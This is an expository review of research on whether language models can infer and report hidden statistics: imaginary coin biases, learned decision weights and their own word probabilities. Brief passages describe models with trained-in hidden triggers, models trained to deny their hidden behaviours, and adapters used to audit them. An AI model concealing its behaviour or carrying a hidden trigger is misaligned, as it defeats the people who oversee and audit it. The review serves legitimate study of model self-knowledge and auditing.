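A model that reports how often each American state comes up in its training data may only be repeating what it knows about the states' populations. Researchers can rule this out by asking about something they invented. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on flips of imaginary coins, then asked the models how the coins were biased. Each training document gave the result of one flip and none gave a bias, so a model could learn the bias only by combining information from many documents.

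"Connecting the Dots" calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model infers a general fact from many observations, and out-of-context because those observations are in its training data, not in the prompt.

### Four invented coins

The coins were named KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. In every run, two of them were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 80 per cent of the time in half of the runs and 70 per cent in the other half. The models trained on 1,500 examples per coin and saw each example four times. The examples came in 15 formats, all resembling Python code. In the simplest format, the user's message was a short program that flips KLS and prints the result, and the reply was H or T. In another, the program checked a bet on the coin, and the reply was "success" or "fail".

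The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 24 times and GPT-4 eight times, varying which coin had which bias so that the models could not infer a coin's bias from its name. No website mentions the coin KLS, so the models had no outside knowledge of it. The coin exists only in the training data, so the usual gap between the data and the world does not arise.

A model that outputs 0.8 for every coin will be right about every 0.8 coin, even if it has learned nothing about individual coins. For most open questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore used a baseline of shuffled names. They took the right answer for one name and measured the probability the model gave it when the question contained a randomly chosen name instead. A model that always outputs 0.8 gets the same score with the right name as with shuffled names, so it does not beat the baseline. The baseline also controls for hints in the wording,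 since only the name changes. Comparing with the model before fine-tuning would have been too easy a test, because that model often refuses to answer questions about unfamiliar things.

### Seventy heads or eighty?

GPT-3.5 did better than its baselines on questions about the direction of the bias, such as whether the coin KLS is more likely to land heads, how much to bet on it, or which of the four coins to use to get heads. But it failed when asked whether a coin was biased or fair. GPT-4 did very well on both kinds of question.

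Both models had much more trouble with the size of the bias. In one test, they had to write the Python code for a coin, including its probability of heads. Scores were low, though above the baseline. Any answer within 0.1 of the truth counted as correct, so 0.75 would have been correct for both a 0.7 coin and a 0.8 coin. In a stricter test, the model had to choose whether 70 heads or 80 heads was more likely in 100 flips of KLS.

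Every model preferred the answer 80, even those trained on 70 per cent coins, but the models trained on 80 per cent coins gave it a higher probability. From that probability alone, the researchers could tell which coins a model had trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. These results are unlikely to be luck. If four of the eight GPT-4 models were trained on each kind of coin, a random ordering would separate them perfectly, in the right direction, one time in 70, and the GPT-3.5 result is far less likely by chance.

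### Why it takes about 120 flips

Telling a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time takes many flips, even for someone who remembers every one. In n flips of a coin with bias p, the share of heads varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.458/√n for the first coin and 0.4/√n for the second. The best method is to guess the second coin if the share of heads is above a chosen cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8, and the first coin otherwise.

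With many flips the share of heads roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 10 per cent of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and another 10 per cent as far below it. To be right 90 per cent of the time about either coin, the cut-off has to be 1.28 standard deviations above 0.7 and 1.28 below 0.8. These two distances must add up to the gap between the coins:

1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4)/√n = 0.1

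This gives √n ≈ 11 and n ≈ 121, with the cut-off at about 75 per cent heads. Treutlein and colleagues calculated the exact minimum as 122, or 200 for 95 per cent confidence.

They correctly conclude that a model needs to combine at least 122 training examples to reach 90 per cent confidence, but their 24 runs don't prove that the models did so. The models succeeded in 22 runs, or 92 per cent, but with so few runs the true success rate could be as low as 73 per cent, which would take only about 28 flips. Even so, no model could have reached this accuracy by remembering one or two documents.

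### What an experimenter can see and a user can't

The sorting result does not show that the models could report the bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained on 80 per cent coins give the answer "80" a probability of 75 per cent, and models trained on 70 per cent coins give it 60 per cent. An experimenter with all the models can sort them correctly by setting a threshold at about 67 per cent. But someone with only one model, trained on a 70 per cent coin, would usually get the wrong answer, "80", when asking for the bias.

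Looking up the probability wouldn't help this person much, because 60 per cent can't be interpreted without other models to compare it with. They would have to train more copies of the same model on coins with known biases, which nobody can do for a commercial model's pretraining data. The experiment is strong evidence that information about the size of the bias affects the model's answers. But asking one model about one coin was no more accurate than always guessing 80 per cent.

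### The models exaggerated the coins

The low scores may not be entirely due to the models failing to report the bias they learned, because the models also predicted the flips badly. After training on a coin with 80 per cent heads, they gave heads a probability of about 97 per cent on average. For 70 per cent coins the figure was about 82 per cent.

This is strange, since the usual training penalty is lowest when the model's probability matches the data. For an 80 per cent coin, the average penalty is 0.50 at a probability of 0.8 and 0.73 at 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 the model would get by treating the coin as fair. Treutlein and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Post-training on human preferences is known to make models' probabilities more extreme, and may have done so here. Alternatively, OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose exact procedure is secret, may do something that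 helps with ordinary tasks but distorts this one.

The exaggeration may explain the preference for 80 heads. If a model gives heads a probability of 82 per cent, 80 describes its own predictions better than 70 does, even though it is wrong about the data. To test this idea, the researchers rescored the answers, counting the learned biases as correct. In the coding test, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, while the scores on the choice between two numbers didn't change. The researchers call the results inconclusive, so it remains unclear whether the models were reporting the flips in their training data or their own predictions.

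### Cities and functions

Treutlein and colleagues ran the same kind of test on other hidden facts. In one test, GPT-3.5 learned the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The distances had random errors of up to 200 kilometres, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't just name a near neighbour. When asked which city a code name stood for, it gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. It could also use what it had worked out to pick the local food from five dishes, giving the right one an average probability of 57 per cent. The other four dishes came from nearby countries.

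The researchers chose five large, famous cities as the hidden cities because knowledge from pretraining could override the evidence in the new data. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models' answer was Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. An auditor would have the same problem with unexpected data.

In another task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name, from examples of inputs and outputs. The model could often write out a function's definition, even an arbitrary one such as x + 883, but its accuracy varied between functions. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time and x + 5 almost never. For x + 5 it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had apparently learned that the function added a small number, but not which one.

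A model can associate what it learns with a name like KLS or "City 50337". Web text has few such labels, and nobody marks the documents that together reflect some regularity. Treutlein and colleagues came closest to this situation with a task that used no names. Each document showed three inputs and their outputs under one of two functions, chosen at random. Both functions came from a list of five that included x − 1 and 3x. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but it did poorly when asked to pick out the two functions, though still better than its baseline. This task is the most relevant of all to pretraining data, and the large gap between predicting and reporting gives reason to doubt that models can accurately report the statistics of that data.

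### Putting the flips in the prompt

Instead of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the examples, Treutlein and colleagues tried putting up to 200 relevant ones in the prompt at a time. The model had to answer without reasoning step by step first. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on the coins and the cities. Two hundred flips are enough for 95 per cent confidence, so the model had the evidence but couldn't use it.

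The researchers conclude from this failure that GPT-3.5 more likely learned something about the bias during fine-tuning than worked it out when asked. A fine-tuned model might in principle recall many of its training examples and work out the bias from those. But if GPT-3.5 can't do this with the flips in its prompt, it is unlikely to manage it from memory.

This argument is weaker for newer models. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, put flips in the prompts of several small open models and measured the probability of heads for the next flip. The models initially expected heads too often. As the prompts included more flips, the predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though the models gave recent flips extra weight. Even 100 flips didn't fully correct the predictions.

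These are predictions of the next flip, which is a different task from stating the bias. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both in open models. The researchers showed each model a record of 64 flips, varied the share of heads, and calculated how much the model's answer changed with it. A slope of 1 means the answer changed as much as the record did, and a slope of 0 means it didn't change. Llama-3.1-8B's predictions for the next flip had a slope of 0.74. But when the researchers asked the three smallest models how many heads to expect in the next 100 flips, the slopes were only 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32.

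When the question was instead about the probability of heads on the next flip, the slopes for the same three models rose to between 0.43 and 0.66. Qwen3-8B, one of the three, reached 0.96 on the original question after it wrote out its count of the heads. The larger Qwen3.8-27B had a slope of 0.97 without writing out a count. A current model of that size can therefore state the bias of a coin from flips in its prompt, which GPT-3.5 could not do in 2024. If such a model passed the coin test after fine-tuning, researchers would have to check again whether it had learned the bias in training or worked it out when asked.

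### One direction inside the model

It is odd that training a model to print H or T should change its answers to questions in English. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation, which they tested on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. They found that fine-tuning can amount to adding nearly the same list of numbers, v, every time to the activations h, the numbers that a model holds for each token:

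h → h + v

Such a list is called a steering vector because adding it pushes the model in one direction. Suppose the model already has a direction that represents caution, and uses it both to choose between options and to describe somebody's character. Training the model to make safe choices will strengthen that direction, so the model will also describe itself as cautious, even though no training example asked it to describe anything.

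To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to consistently choose either risky or safe options. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. They put the add-on in a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 additions lay almost exactly along one line, even though the Trafalgar passage had nothing to do with risk. When the researchers translated the direction for safe choices into words, the results included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

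They then trained a single steering vector instead of the add-on. On the risk, city and function tasks, these models answered the test questions at least as well as the fine-tuned ones. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the invented name, such as "City 12345".

The coin task was not among their tests, but the idea would easily apply to it. Fine-tuning could attach a vector meaning "usually lands heads" to the name KLS, which would affect both the predicted flips and the answers about the coin. This might explain why the models reported the direction of the bias more accurately than its size, if 70 and 80 per cent differ only in how strongly the model adds that vector. Researchers could test this guess on an open model.

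When Wang and colleagues trained add-ons in all of Gemma's layers, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, the model almost completely failed the test questions about cities and functions. Their explanation therefore covers a restricted kind of training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked similarly.

Repeated training runs for the same function, such as "divide by four", produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions. If Gemma had a single direction for the function, every run should have found it. The obvious candidate was the difference between the model's activations for the real concept and for the invented name, but none of the vectors was close to it. Translating the vector for Tokyo into words produced gibberish.

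In another task, Gemma had to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Both the add-on and the steering vector learned this almost perfectly, which is surprising for the vector because it is the same with or without the trigger. But neither version of the model could report that it had a trigger, so this is another case of a model following a pattern it can't state. The steering-vector account doesn't explain why the model could report plain risk-taking but not the trigger.

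*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account, tracing both the correct and the false inferences that models make after fine-tuning to a single mechanism. If this account is right, a model's ability to state a fact that isn't explicit in its training data doesn't guarantee that the data support it, and the check with shuffled names becomes more important.

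### No repetition on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the coin task on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a reading list by Evans (2026), who co-authored the original coin study, includes four works on this kind of inductive reasoning, and only the original uses coins. All the coin results therefore come from two old commercial models, trained through a service that seems to have distorted the probabilities in question.

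Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on every task given to both except stating the size of a coin's bias. But a related test on GPT-4o had mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned it on descriptions of three invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which always answers in German. They then showed it sample conversations and asked for its name. It could identify itself as Pangolin but struggled with the other two. One of these, Axolotl, prefers words that begin with a vowel, and GPT-4o gave that name less often after seeing Axolotl's answers than before. This test puts the facts in training and the examples in the prompt, the reverse of the coin task, and it involves no frequencies.

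A good replication would use an open model and ordinary training, stopped once the model's predictions matched the coins' biases. It would also need more than two sizes of bias. Plotting stated bias against true bias for coins at every tenth from 0.1 to 0.9 would show whether the model states the biases accurately or only ranks them correctly. The later experiments closest to this design instead train models to use particular decision weights, which determine how much each factor counts when the model makes a choice.

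## Stating how much weight each factor gets in a learned preference

Someone choosing a flat gives some weight to its price, size, light and outside noise. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed hidden weights of this kind, then asked the models what the weights were. The models had to answer in numbers, the type of answer on which models had done worst with the coins.

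### Choices that follow hidden weights

The researchers set up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's two options always differed in the same five attributes. The researchers drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each of these attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The character chose the option with the higher weighted total.

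Each training example described two options and gave the character's choice as A or B. There were 5,000 examples, 50 per character, and the models trained on each one three times. None of the examples included the weight a character gave to any factor.

Plunkett and colleagues had to use the models' choices to infer which weights the models had learned. For example, rents might range from £1,000 to £2,000 and sizes from 40 to 100 square metres, and Macbeth's weights might be 60 for size and −30 for rent. Dividing the difference between two options in rent or size by that attribute's range puts both attributes on the same scale.

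| Flat A compared with flat B | A's lead in the weighted total | Choice | Weight of size relative to rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m² larger, £500 dearer | 60 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5 = 15 | A | more than 1 |
| 18 m² larger, £800 dearer | 60 × 0.3 − 30 × 0.8 = −6 | B | less than 2.67 |
| 24 m² larger, £700 dearer | 60 × 0.4 − 30 × 0.7 = 3 | A | more than 1.75 |

Someone who sees only these choices, and knows that Macbeth likes space and dislikes high rents, can work out that size counts between 1.75 and 2.67 times as much as rent. The true ratio is 2, and seeing more choices would narrow the range. But the observer could never learn the overall scale of the weights, because weights of 40 and −20 lead to the same choices as 60 and −30.

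Real choices are less consistent, so the researchers used logistic regression, which treats each choice as a matter of probability:

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(w<sub>size</sub>d<sub>size</sub> + w<sub>rent</sub>d<sub>rent</sub>)</sup>)

Here each d is the difference between the flats on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range, and each w is the attribute's weight. Fitting finds the weights that best match the choices. With weights of 6 and −3, for instance, the probability of choosing A is 82 per cent for the first pair, 35 per cent for the second and 57 per cent for the third, so the probability is near 50 per cent when the choice is close. For each character, Plunkett and colleagues fitted five weights to 50 new choices that the model made after fine-tuning.

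### What the models stated

These recovered weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences well. The researchers then showed the models more pairs of options and asked them to report, without stating a decision, how heavily they were weighting each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100. They averaged ten answers per character.

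The stated weights correlated with the recovered ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Very roughly, a stated weight had the right sign about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. The same models without the fine-tuning scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result. Like a rank correlation, though, this measure doesn't test the absolute sizes of the weights, so a model that stated every weight at half its true size would score just as well.

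Like the bias of a coin, the weights are a pattern spread over many training examples. Here, though, the model reports the pattern as its own preference, because the question in the prompt is how heavily "you" weighted each dimension.

The right answer could therefore be either the weights behind the training data or the weights behind the model's behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues scored the reports against behaviour, but the two sets of weights were so similar that the experiment can hardly show which one the models were reporting. The prompt also told the model to imagine being Macbeth, so it may have reported a fact about a character's taste in flats, much as the earlier models reported a fact about the coin KLS.

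### Training on correct reports

Plunkett and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on one correct report for each of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

The correct reports gave the hidden weights behind the training data, although the tests still compared the models' answers with their behaviour. Where a model's behaviour departed from the hidden weights, it probably leaned towards common sense, such as most people's preference for larger flats. The researchers used the hidden weights because they didn't want the models to improve just by learning to report those departures.

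The training on reports also made the models better at describing preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. The researchers introduced 100 new characters facing new kinds of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, so that the models had to rely on their own ideas of what each character would like. For these decisions, the correlation between stated and recovered weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini after the training on reports.

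Some of this apparent gain in self-knowledge could come from a better understanding of the question. A model that avoids noisy flats might give noise a weight of 80, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the correct answer under the scoring rules is −80. Training on fifty correctly completed reports would clear up that misunderstanding and raise the correlation for every kind of decision. Recomputing the correlation without the weights' signs, before and after training, would show how much of the gain comes from clearing up this misunderstanding.

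Newer models without this training also report their preferences imperfectly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) fitted weights to the choices of four models, including GPT-5-mini, and these weights predicted 80 per cent of the models' new choices. When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, their answers matched the fitted weights only 61 per cent of the time.

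### Could an outsider do as well?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) calls the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in its field. It also raises the main objection to the study, that anyone can estimate the weights from the model's behaviour, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The model then has an advantage only over an observer who hasn't seen its choices.

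Plunkett and colleagues have good reason to think that the models did not infer their weights by observing their own choices. Each choice and each report took place in a separate conversation, and the report prompt told the model not to output its decision, so the model could not see any of its choices when it reported its weights. However, the models might have inferred the weights from remembered training examples, as might also have happened with the coins, although GPT-3.5 failed to infer a coin's bias even when the flips were in its prompt.

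The models' stated weights probably don't count as privileged access under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), which requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. Suppose an outsider sees ten choices by a perfectly consistent character, the same number as the reports that the researchers averaged. The outsider estimates each attribute's weight by averaging the difference between the chosen and rejected options. By a rough calculation, these estimates would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the true weights, which matches the models after their training on reports and is well above their 0.5 before it. Real models choose less consistently, so the outsider would do somewhat worse with them, but choosing A or B takes less computation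 than writing out five weights.

In a similar task, people report their own weights more accurately than outsiders can guess them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then state how much weight they gave each attribute. The correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights that best fitted their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and were paid for guessing that person's weights correctly. Their average correlations were still lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

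Plunkett and colleagues point out that their trained models come close to the human figure of 0.80. The comparison slightly overstates how well people do, since about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without those people, the averages for homes were 0.75 and 0.82. More importantly, Plunkett and colleagues didn't test an outside observer, which they could have done by putting a character's choices in the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning and asking it for the weights.

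Even an accurate report might not depend on the preference it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) explain in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that fine-tuning might separately make a model take risks and store the fact that it takes risks. In that case, a model that stopped taking risks would still report taking them. Stored facts could also fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply one for every situation.

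This is a serious problem for predicting what a model will do next. It matters much less for learning about training data, because a stored fact that came from the data and describes it correctly is what one is looking for.

### A change in a single direction

Later experiments looked inside models to find out how a preference and a report about it are connected. Most of them used low-rank adapters, the add-ons known as LoRA. Each layer of a model contains tables of numbers, called weight matrices, which turn one list of numbers, x, into another by multiplication. (These are not decision weights.) A low-rank adapter leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

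output = (W + (α/r)BA)x

The number r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the adapter. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. For that matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has 256,000 numbers, and one of rank 1 has 8,000. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying A by x gives one number, which measures how strongly the input matches a pattern. The adapter adds B to the output in proportion to that number, so it can change the output only along one line. A steering vector is simpler still, because it adds the same vector whatever the input.

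In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how small an adapter can be and still make a model describe its new behaviour. They trained open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model tries to get the other person to say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

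| Behaviour | Rank 32, all layers | Rank 1, one layer | Steering vector taken from the rank-1 adapter | Steering vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter in one layer did about as well as the much larger adapter on the risk and code tasks, and somewhat worse on the secret-word task. Bozoukov and colleagues report the best layer for each task, which slightly favours the small adapter. A single steering vector captured most of the effect. Wang and colleagues had already shown the same for risk-taking, and this result extends their finding to two more behaviours.

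The ability is specific to each domain. Bozoukov and colleagues compared the directions of the risk and code vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The values ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. When they applied the risk vectors to questions about code, or the code vectors to questions about risk, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers described the behaviour in question. Removing everything the risk vectors shared with the code vectors left the answers about risk almost unchanged. They found no sign of a general direction for self-knowledge that training could strengthen for all domains at once.

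Researchers disagree about what this means. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) interprets the steering-vector result for risk as evidence that such reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the vector just makes the model more likely to answer "risk" when a question offers the word. Many of the questions ask for a single word, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Such a vector seems too simple to explain the results of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models had to learn 500 different weights and state the right five for each character.

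### Accurate choices first, accurate reports later

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on factor weights with open models, which they could examine during training. They trained rank-8 adapters in every layer of five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. They did not train any of the models on reports.

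All five models learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between recovered and hidden weights. Before training, all but the smallest had reported their preferences somewhat accurately, probably because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences destroyed this agreement, and only the largest model began to regain it. For reasons nobody has explained, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, meaning they tended to report the opposite of what they preferred.

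After adjusting the training settings for the largest model, Atkinson and colleagues followed it more closely:

| Training step | Recovered and hidden weights | Stated and recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's choices were good by step 1,000 and improved only a little after that, while its reports went from poor to very accurate. The model saw 32 choices per step and had by then seen about 960 choices per character. A test at step 1,000 would have suggested that the model couldn't report its preferences at all.

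To find out what had changed, the researchers switched off the adapter in more and more layers and measured when the choices and reports got worse. In the later version of the model, the important layers came five or six layers earlier than in the version from step 1,000. The researchers suggest that the parts of a model that put information into words can use a preference only if it is stored in an early enough layer.

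An experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. The model had failed to report its preferences when the adapter covered all 40 of its layers. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers left the accuracy at about zero or below, so the adapter's location mattered, not just its size.

They also tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the adapter. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on top of each of the two versions of the large model. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the later version reported well. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the small adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 for the models that reported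 well and 0.08 for the others. They confirmed the difference by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring the effect on the other. The models that reported poorly needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to reproduce the same share of the full effect.

This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can draw on the same stored preference as the choices, rather than on a separate fact. But all the models that reported well were built on one version of the model and all those that reported poorly on the other, so the gap might come from some other effect of the longer training. Atkinson and colleagues also looked within the version from step 1,000, which reported some characters' weights much better than others. The similarity correlated with accuracy at only 0.20 in that version, and the 95 per cent confidence interval nearly reached zero. The two groups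 in the main test also overlapped in similarity, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's report is reliable.

The delay may be specific to Qwen3. When the researchers trained Google's Gemma-4 31B, its reports either improved together with its choices or stayed poor. The delay also disappeared when the large Qwen3 model could reason in writing before answering. Evidently, the model could access the preferences it had learned by step 1,000 if it could take several reasoning steps. It may, for example, have imagined a few choices and inferred the weights from them, which would make it more like an outside observer.

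### One adapter for many models

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model to report its own preferences. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead trained a single adapter to work across many related models. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as always buying the cheapest home. They then trained the adapter across these copies so that each would describe its behaviour when asked. Anyone can attach the finished adapter to a new copy whose behaviour is unknown.

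The researchers tested this on 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The method also worked better on larger models. On new behaviours of the kinds used in training, 38 per cent of descriptions were correct for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77 per cent for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, fewer than 10 per cent were correct at every size.

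All these behaviours had been trained in deliberately. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used 213 fine-tuned models published by others to train adapters to report unplanned side effects as well, such as a greater willingness to help with harmful requests. The adapters worked to some extent on models and types of harm not seen in training.

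In both studies, the adapter mainly learns to describe how a fine-tuned model differs from the original model. Shenoy and colleagues also tested two behaviours that were already present in the original model, as everything learned in pretraining is. The share of answers that described the behaviour fell from 22 to 8 per cent for one and from 26 to 10 per cent for the other.

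## Does a model know its own word probabilities better than an outsider does?

The experiments on decision weights did not settle whether an outsider who had seen a model's choices could describe its preferences as well as the model could. Word probabilities allow a cleaner test, because anyone who can run an open model can compute the exact probability it gives any sentence. They are also closer to the training data, since pretraining pushes them towards the frequencies in the corpus. If a model could report its own word probabilities accurately, its reports could reveal a good deal about which words tend to follow which in its training text.

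### Reading a probability and asking for it

You can calculate a model's probability for a sentence without asking the model about it, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each word after the words before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 at the start of a sentence, then "keys" 0.001, "are" 0.3 and "lost" 0.02. The probability of "The keys are lost" is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.02, or 6 in 10 million. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.01 after "The keys", and "lost" is still 0.02, the probability of "The keys is lost" is 2 in 100 million, 30 times lower.

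*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares probabilities read directly from models with the answers models give when asked about the same text. For example, one can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and look up its probabilities for "is" and "are" as the next word. One can also quote those words in a question about which word is most likely to come next, and look up the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. A model that reported its probabilities perfectly would give the same numbers both times.

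Hu and Levy tested three small open models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible ending (does an archer release an "arrow" or an "interview"?), judged single sentences, and chose between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. With few exceptions, reading a model's probabilities directly gave results at least as good as asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from word prediction.

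A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model, but it couldn't answer "Is this sentence grammatical?"

They also explain why a sentence's probability does not by itself show whether the sentence is grammatical. OpenAI's GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one point of grammar but mean nearly the same thing, so that the probability of the subject matter largely cancels out.

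### Twenty-one models and their near-twins

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether a model's answers fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's. It used 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without extra training.

The first experiment used 1,048 minimal pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred one sentence by taking the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities. In the example with the keys, this is ln 30, or about 3.4. They then asked the model about the pair using eight different prompts. One asked which sentence is better, 1 or 2, and another asked which sentence the model was more likely to produce "as a large language model". They scored the answers the same way, by comparing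 the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They also swapped the order of the sentences to cancel any preference for the first option.

A model's answers may match its own probabilities better than another model's only because the two models are different. The invented numbers below illustrate this problem. Each number is a preference for the first sentence of a pair over the second, so a negative number means the second sentence was preferred.

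| Sentence pair | A's answers | A's probabilities | B's probabilities | C's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Correlation with A's answers | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with A's probabilities | | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Model A's answers fit its own probabilities much better than they fit C's (0.8 compared with 0.3), but they fit B's just as well as its own. B is a near-twin of A, so A's answers seem to reflect something the two have in common. A comparison of only A and C would have missed this and suggested that A has special knowledge of itself. To show such privileged access, A's answers would have to fit its own probabilities better than B's by more than the difference between A and B would explain.

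For two sizes of OLMo, Song and colleagues used very similar copies trained on the same data in a different order. They also used base models paired with their post-trained versions, models from the same family, and unrelated models. They then used a regression to estimate whether being the same model made any difference after accounting for similarity.

Almost all the models did well by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about which sentences were hard. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 means that two methods agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means that they always agree. If both methods were right 90 per cent of the time, for instance, they would agree on 82 per cent of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that only to 86.5 per cent. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked which sentence was grammatical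 than when judged by their probabilities, so they can't simply have been reading their answers off those probabilities.

For the main analysis, the researchers kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The answers fitted the probabilities of closely related models about as well, and the correlation with those of unrelated models was only 0.03 lower on average. After the adjustment for similarity, a model had no advantage with its own probabilities. If anything, the estimates for the less closely related models were slightly higher.

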